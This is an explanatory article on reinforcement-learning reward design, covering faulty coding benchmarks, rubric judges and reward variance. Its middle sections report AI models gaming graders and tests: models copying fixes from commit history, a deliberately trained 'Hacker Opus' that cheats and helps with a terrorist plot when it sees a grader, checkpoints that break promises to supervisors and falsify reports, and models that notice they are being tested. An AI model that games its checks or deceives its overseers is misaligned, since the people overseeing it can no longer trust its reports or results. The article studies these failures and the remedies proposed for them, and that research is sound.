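In the toy task, the model had to predict the next "arm" but could also answer −1, an arm that did not exist. With the logarithmic score, it soon answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.00, the best possible, even though its accuracy was also 0. With the squared error, the model kept predicting real arms, was right 34.4 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

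The toy result confirms the algebra, but judging its own chances may be harder for a model on real questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* objects that models have no mechanism for distinguishing what they do not know from what is inherently ambiguous. The squared-error reward does not require that distinction, because q only has to match the chance that the grader will accept the answer. q therefore tracks correctness only as well as the grader does. If a model has learned that the stored answers to a certain type of question are often wrong, it should state low confidence even when it is sure of the truth.

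### When the check is wrong

Checks are wrong more often than the word "verifiable" suggests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 software-repair tasks from open-source projects and grades each repair by running tests. It was a standard measure of progress until OpenAI rejected it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated*, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed and found faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific function names that the task description did not mention, and in 18.8 per cent they checked unrelated features.

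The audit found faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4 per cent of those audited and about 16 per cent of all 500. The Decoder mistakenly reported 59.4 per cent as the share of the whole benchmark. The audit could not show how many of the other tasks have faults, and it was badly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions because it concentrated on tasks that the model failed. OpenAI also found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could recall some of the original repairs, so they had probably seen them in training.

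OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set from Scale AI, but later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A programmer who solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would pass about 70 per cent, so if both figures are right, at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks.

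Some of those passes may be lucky, since a model can sometimes guess the solution to a vague task, and others may be copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

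OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust, and The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for criticising SWE-bench Verified. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of all of SWE-bench Pro, which also found that 15 to 24 per cent of cases were unsolvable because the task was ambiguous or the tests required details such as an exact class name.

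These are evaluation sets, and the private task collections that developers train on may have more faults or fewer. If tasks with the same faults were used to compute rewards, the faults would shape the model's behaviour. Random errors would do the least damage. If a grader wrongly rejects a fraction a of correct programs and wrongly accepts a fraction b of incorrect ones, the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect programs shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the difference is 0.75, so training still favours correct programs.

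The faults in the audits are not random in this way. If the tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, correct repairs that use any other name score 0. If every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt uses the required name, the update reinforces whatever led to it, which might be memory of the original project or a search through the files for the tests. Tests that are too lenient reward shortcuts more directly, because on a hard problem, shortcuts pass more often than honest attempts.

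Anthropic tested the effect of such tasks in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, which they nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. On tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, it would help with such requests if it was told in the prompt that its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

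Commercial models differ widely in how often they exploit a grader. The testing company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios in which a model could score well without completing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports exploitation rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developers' training methods presumably matter a good deal, but the ranking does not show which parts of them affect the rates.

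### Following the grader

Hacker Opus raises the possibility that a model might learn something more general than a collection of tricks, which is to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

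The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that presented a claim about the grader as fact. They did this rather than put the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it there or recognise a test. The documents described only what the grader rewarded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

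Early trials had a flaw. When a model read that the grader rewarded one coding style, it sometimes inferred that users wanted that style too, so adopting it could have been an attempt to serve users. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

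gap = rate of single quotes in the first copy − rate of single quotes in the second copy

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers did the same for two other style choices, and also tested conflicts between the grader and users and between the grader and a fictional EU law.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

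Another experiment replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
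|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents. Most of its gap therefore comes from becoming honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developer supposedly wanted the task finished. A second evaluation, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

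To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. The measurements mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. On one choice of style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

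By the covariance formula, training makes reward-seeking more common if it gets more reward than following the developer's intentions on the same prompts. A flawless check would reward both equally, so faulty tasks are a plausible source of the difference. Højmark and colleagues stress instead that tracking the grader is a strategy that works in many environments. Neither explanation implies that the model wants reward for its own sake. In the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one commenter doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, and thinks its determination to solve the task is limited to certain coding contexts.

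In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result on another model, Olmo 3, during a training course. The attempt used published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and the effect did not appear. The code, documents and outputs are public, so others can check this work, but they cannot check the work on the o3 checkpoints.

Differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. According to *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO before reinforcement learning, whereas the o3 run had no safety training. OpenAI's run was also a production run for a leading commercial model and probably used far more reinforcement learning. The method may not transfer easily, either. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively, and they warn that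 a null result on a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the setup is poor. Testing a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help distinguish these explanations. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary RLVR comes from a single run.

RLVR does seem to affect Olmo in a related way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. Such remarks rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RLVR. They were about twice as frequent in Olmo 3.1 as in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and the only difference between the two models is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. A model can notice that it is in a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader, so this result is compatible with the failed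 replication.

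## Rubrics and model judges

An exact check requires a known answer, and many requests have none. If a parent writes "My baby has a fever", a good reply explains when the baby needs a doctor, avoids dangerous advice and is short enough to read in a hurry. A rubric turns requirements like these into weighted criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

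### Adding up the criteria

Let gₖ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds for the answer, and 0 if not. A positive weight wₖ goes with something the answer should do, and a negative weight goes with a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

R = [ Σ wₖgₖ (positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative weights) ] / Σ |wₖ| (all weights)

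An answer earns points for meeting the positive criteria and for avoiding the faults, so R always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the rubric for the fever question gives 5 points for saying that a baby under three months needs urgent care, 3 for advising fluids, and −2 for recommending aspirin. The weights add up to 10 in absolute value:

| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent-care advice only | (5 + 0 + 2)/10 | 0.7 |
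| The same, plus a sentence about fluids | (5 + 3 + 2)/10 | 1.0 |
| The same again, plus a false claim that antibiotics cure most fevers | (5 + 3 + 2)/10 | 1.0 |
| Fluids only | (0 + 3 + 2)/10 | 0.5 |
| Nothing at all | (0 + 0 + 2)/10 | 0.2 |

Adding one stock sentence about fluids raises the score from 0.7 to 1.0, whether or not this parent needed it. The falsehood does not lower the score because no criterion mentions antibiotics.

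Some rubrics instead subtract points for faults and divide by the positive weights alone. The first answer would then score 5/8, or 0.625. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant factor and a constant offset, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either.

### From a medical test to a reward

Training used written criteria before it used rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model judged outputs against a fixed list of principles, and Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that used written rules as rewards for safety. Both methods applied the same list to many prompts.

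HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, made prompt-specific criteria widely known. It tests models on 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), these cover, for example, facts the answer must include and jargon it should avoid, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones an answer meets.

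Two months later, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) trained on scores of this kind in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with a reference answer as a guide. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a pitfall 0.9. They point out that an exact check is a rubric with a single criterion.

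Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of combining a rubric's criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a program computes the weighted average. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose exact weights. Implicit aggregation did best, beating training on marks from a judge that had no rubric by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Using the same rubric for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

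HealthBench also uses rubrics, so part of the larger gain may reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. A smaller experiment, scored on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, gives some idea of where the gain comes from:

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
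| A rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The paper reports that even its weakest rubric significantly outperformed the reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. A rubric was clearly better only when its writer was human or had a good answer to work from.

### When the judge misreads the rubric

A policy trained on a rubric can raise its score by satisfying the criteria or by writing text that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured how much of the improvement came from the judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, with one run in each field using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another using a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the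 same answers against the same criteria.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then computed the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
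| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The share of new credits that were wrong showed no upward trend under the strong judge, but under the weak one it eventually reached nearly two-thirds in medicine. The same problem occurred with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the share again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

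A judge can agree with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria and still be wrong about 39 per cent of new credits, because new credits may be a small share of all criteria. Suppose that out of 100 criteria, the policy learns to meet six more, and the judge starts wrongly crediting four others. Those four are only 4 per cent of the criteria but 40 per cent of the apparent improvement. Training responds to differences in reward, so the error rate among new credits is a better guide to what the policy is learning than the error rate across all criteria.

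HealthBench served as a check independent of the training judge. When the medical policy was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The paper describes this drop as a quarter of the gain, but the scores it lists imply about a fifth. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

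The panel is more trusted than the weak judge, but it can also be wrong. Its members agreed with one another on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria, but matched the marks of medical and science experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B did. The weak judge was further from the experts, but by only about 4 to 6 points on a measure that balances the two kinds of error. Some of the disagreement between the weak judge and the panel may therefore come from tendencies that the frontier models share. The decline on HealthBench is evidence that the policy did get worse, although GPT-4.1 marked those answers too. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

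### Three kinds of misreading

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. They used a language model to describe the structure of each mistake in one sentence, then sorted the descriptions into three families.

In 36.0 per cent of cases, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to recommend both urgent care and fluids, the judge might give full credit for recommending fluids alone. The judge made these mistakes even though it was instructed to mark a criterion met only if every part of it was.

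In 34.6 per cent of cases, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. For example, an answer that lists the dangers of fever in a newborn might get credit for advising a hospital visit, even though it never mentions one. This category also includes credit for a recommendation that lacks the explanation the criterion required.

The remaining 29.4 per cent were imprecise matches, in which the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the required claim. For example, it might credit "watch the temperature closely" when the criterion requires a specific temperature.

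The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. Narrower criteria should help with the first family, because a criterion with only one part leaves no room for a judge to give full credit when only some parts are met.

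Most judge errors also run in the same direction, with the judge accepting criteria that the answer doesn't meet. In a separate project described below, the training judge wrongly rejected at most 3.1 per cent of criteria late in training but wrongly accepted far more. The policy had learned to produce answers that appeared to meet the rubric, and there is no comparable pressure to produce answers that meet it without appearing to.

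### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic that needs no judge. The self-internalization gap compares how the policy answers when its prompt includes the rubric and when it doesn't.

The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 questions while it can see the rubric. The software then calculates how probable the same policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it:

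Δ = average of [ ln π(y | x) − ln π(y | x, rubric) ] / number of tokens in y

If the tokens of such an answer have a typical probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, Δ is ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. Δ moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. −Δ estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

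The policy can serve as its own standard because it was already good at following a rubric included in its prompt. Before any training, the panel judged that the medical model satisfied about 75 per cent of the rubric's weight with the criteria in its prompt and about 25 per cent without them. The best checkpoint of the weak-judge run reached only 38 per cent without them. The model could therefore already meet most of the criteria but could not reliably identify which ones a question called for.

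In all four runs, Δ correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. In the comparison of three policy sizes, stopping where Δ peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13 per cent below the best. Stopping where the training judge's score peaked gave one between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent below the best. Δ was therefore a good guide to when to stop, though the loss it avoided was small.

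A high Δ means that the policy has absorbed the rubric, but it doesn't show whether the rubric is good. A model that follows a bad rubric when shown it, and then learns to follow it unprompted, would look like a success.

### When the rubric omits what matters

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would not penalize the false claim about antibiotics. To look for failures of this kind, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The same three frontier models judged the responses with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

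The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics help to explain why. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors and other faults carried 8.6 per cent. A rubric writer can list facts that belong in an answer more easily than all the ways in which it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.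 The largest rise was for disclaimer criteria, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

The rubric-free judges were not fully neutral, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, so an answer three times as long would tend to score lower even if its sentences were just as reliable. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was essentially unrelated to how many criteria they met. The ratings are therefore evidence that answers became longer and contained more errors in total, but only weak evidence that the model's individual claims became less accurate.

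HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 per cent of their weight on criteria that check for absence. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller drop fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the questions also differed.

Overall quality still fell when training used the strong judge, but by less than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

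### Which criterion dominates

Adding scores together also decides which of them the policy learns from, and the weights are only part of this. Suppose the criteria are independent of one another, and the policy now meets criterion k in a fraction p of its answers. By the covariance formula, that fraction rises at a rate of

(wₖ / Σ|w|) × p(1 − p)

In the fever example, suppose the policy gives the urgent-care advice in 1 per cent of its answers and mentions fluids in half. The rates are 0.5 × 0.0099, or about 0.005, for the advice and 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075, for the fluids. The policy therefore learns to mention fluids fifteen times as fast, although that criterion has the smaller weight. The weights have their full effect only near the optimum, which few runs get close to. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the criterion of weight 5 multiplies the odds of an answer that meets it by exp(5), about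 148, and the criterion of weight 3 by exp(3), about 20.

Scale also matters when a developer adds scores from different metrics, because equal weights give more influence to the metric whose scores vary more. If scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a rubric and 2 on a preference model, a plain sum follows the preference model almost entirely. An answer one standard deviation ahead on the preference model beats an answer nine standard deviations ahead on the rubric.

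Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation within the group of answers corrects this. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such method, GDPO. But the division also magnifies differences between scores that barely vary. If the judge fails fifteen of sixteen answers on a criterion and mistakenly passes the other, that answer scores 3.9 standard deviations above the criterion's average.

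### Making criteria stand or fall together

When the reward is a weighted sum of rubric criteria, an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this, more than missing criteria, explains why trained models score higher on rubrics while their answers get worse. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, less than the change of about 1 point from paraphrasing alone.

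Training had the effect expected from these incentives. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on a set of physician-agreed criteria held out from training. For Qwen3-4B, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In a separate set of runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9, so stopping early would not have helped much.

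The remedy, ProRubric, sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

Suppose the urgent-care and fluids criteria form a group of weight 8, and the aspirin criterion stays separate. An answer that mentions only fluids now scores 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the policy gives the urgent-care advice a tenth of the time, always mentioning fluids raises its expected reward by 0.08, compared with 0.3 under the plain sum. The drawback is that an answer that gives only the urgent-care advice also drops to 0.2, even though that advice is more valuable than mentioning fluids.

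These are the results for Qwen3-4B in medicine:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge marks the whole rubric at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the criteria is itself harmful. Much of the other two-thirds could be lost because the rubrics omit important faults, which is Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. ProRubric did no better in medicine than the implicit aggregation Gunjal and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, but it had a clearer advantage in science.

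All the reinforcement-learning methods in the table still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Supervised fine-tuning on answers released with the same rubrics scored 66.3, above the untrained model, with coverage similar to ProRubric's. But it lost 5 points on GPQA-Diamond at this size and 12 with the 8-billion-parameter model. For a model used only as a medical assistant, though, these results give little reason to prefer the reinforcement-learning stage.

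The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about judges that compare answers without a rubric. In science, one such judge preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of pairs and another in 90 per cent. In medicine both preferred the untrained model, in 66 and 94 per cent of pairs, and in writing both strongly preferred the trained one. Judges can also favour long answers, a particular style or whichever answer they see first. Mahmoud and colleagues showed each pair in both orders to cancel the effect of order, but there is no such simple correction for a judge's taste.

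### Changing the rubric at every step

Rubric Dropout, from August 2026, removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of a prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It leaves the remaining criteria unchanged and sums them as before. All answers to the prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric so that their scores are comparable. In a longer version of the fever rubric, the sentence about fluids would add nothing to the score at steps that dropped its criterion.

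If each criterion has a chance f of removal, the average advantage before GRPO's rescaling shrinks by a factor of 1 − f for every answer, and the rescaling largely undoes this. What remains is noise, with a variance of

f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where δₖ is the answer's mark on criterion k minus the group's average mark. Because the weight appears squared, an answer that leads through one heavy criterion gets a much noisier signal than an answer that leads by the same amount through many light ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks aimed at single criteria, though they call it an intuition and not an established mechanism.

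They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, for the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, as it does with preference models. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Dropout | Best gold score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
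| ResearchQA | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline. The best checkpoints with and without dropout scored nearly the same on HealthBench-Hard and differed by about 2 points on ResearchQA, so a developer who can stop at the peak gains little from dropout. Even with dropout, the ResearchQA score fell 16 points from its peak. Each condition had only one run, and for the smallest model, dropping half the criteria made no difference on HealthBench-Hard.

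Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing, removing each independently with a 50 per cent chance eliminates all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which eliminates them half the time, and it improved the gold score further in both fields. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most produced a late HealthBench-Hard average of 27.0, lower than with no intervention. The researchers suspect that the policy was already learning to exploit those criteria.

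### Attacking the rubric before training

The falsehood about antibiotics calls for a new criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, meant to find such gaps in advance. One language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change.

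For example, one rubric checked only whether an answer named the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks until the repair added a check for this error. Repair raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one set of questions, so most of the benefit came from sharper wording.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go. The figure was only 71.7 per cent when a model criticised the rubric without writing an actual bad answer. The researchers then wrote rubrics for 2,000 user requests and trained three policies on them. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6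 to 24.3 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best rival. For Qwen3-4B, the lead over the best rival was only 0.3 points.

The researchers acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence about exploitation, because they did not compare a training judge with a stronger one during training. The attacks also come from a prompted model, which may miss weaknesses that a policy would find over hundreds of updates. Repairing a rubric can add a check for one false claim, but a general criterion against falsehood works only if the judge can identify false claims.

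The three remedies address different parts of the problem, and their scores can't be used to rank them because they come from different models and tests. Rubric Dropout needs no extra calls to a judge, while ProRubric and RubricArmor need a language model to rework every rubric once before training. Combining them may be awkward. A criterion that RubricArmor adds can still be outweighed in a weighted sum by criteria that are easier to satisfy. ProRubric produces only two to five groups, and Rubric Dropout always keeps three items, so it would have little or nothing to remove.

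## Metrics that leave training little to learn

A metric can waste the reinforcement-learning stage even if the model never exploits it. Each update depends on how the scores differ among the model's answers to one prompt. If those answers all score the same, the model learns nothing from them, and if the worse answers score higher, it learns to favor them. Training can also continue after quality has peaked, as it did under the weak rubric judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested.

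The wasted computing adds up even in small experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) needed about 64 GPU hours for each training run on only 374 short programming problems, so they repeated only the most important runs.

### When every answer scores the same

Reward variance is the variance of a metric's scores over the answers that the policy currently gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers, y and y′, drawn independently from the policy:

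Var[r] = ½ × average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of [r(x, y) − average reward] × ∇ ln π(y | x). The average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root mean squares, so

size of gradient ≤ √Var[r] × √(average of |∇ ln π(y | x)|²)

The second factor depends on the network, not the metric. As the reward variance approaches zero, the gradient vanishes, no matter how well the metric would rank answers that the policy never generates.

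For a check that gives 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer is right. The chance that eight answers all get the same score is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

| Chance that an answer is right | Reward variance | Chance that all eight score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

The table is the same for success rates of 50, 20, 10 and 1 per cent, except that below 50 per cent the eight answers are mostly wrong. Identical scores are a more serious loss at 1 per cent than at 99, because the model still has a lot to learn about a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts. At 99 per cent, they mainly waste the time spent generating and grading the answers. Sampling more answers helps only slowly. With 64 answers instead of eight, a prompt with a 99 per cent success rate still produces identical scores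 53 per cent of the time.

Developers can discard groups with identical scores, but only after the software has generated and graded them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards such groups. At a success rate of 99 per cent, only about one in thirteen groups of eight answers has mixed scores, so the software has to generate about 100 answers for each usable group.

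Choosing prompts of medium difficulty avoids some of this waste, since the reward variance, p(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5. But the developer has to estimate p by sampling, and with eight answers the standard error is about 18 percentage points when p is 0.5. The estimate also goes out of date as the model improves, and the selection leaves out the hardest problems. A prompt can also appear to be of medium difficulty because its grader is unreliable. If a grader passed answers at random half the time, every prompt would have an expected success rate of 50 per cent and the highest possible reward variance, but the model would learn nothing about quality.

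Partial credit creates differences in reward among failed attempts. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the reward is the share of three tests a program passes, so passing two earns more than passing one, even if no program passes all three. Partial credit can also lead the policy away from full success, since a program that always returns the same number may pass one test. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, supplied the whole reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71 to 31 per cent. Using the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed kept the trained model from exploiting its scores.

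### Accurate metrics that teach slowly

Preference models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but they can give nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. Suppose a metric scores gibberish 0 and the vague, partial and full summaries of the beach post 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. It ranks every pair correctly, but with the reference probabilities used earlier (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the reward variance is only 0.00006. If the three summaries scored 0, 0.5 and 1 instead, their ranking would be the same but the variance would be 2,500 times as large.

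Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training. The time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for both the metric's own score and true quality. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives shrink with the variance, so a small initial gradient cannot grow quickly.

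A second theorem compares two preference models for the same starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives the policy's likely answers such similar scores that training can take arbitrarily long. The other gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else and ranks almost all other pairs wrongly. If there are 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2 per cent, yet the time it takes to improve the policy depends mainly on how often the policy already writes the good answer. At almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some preference models and slow with others, but Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is harmful. For best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

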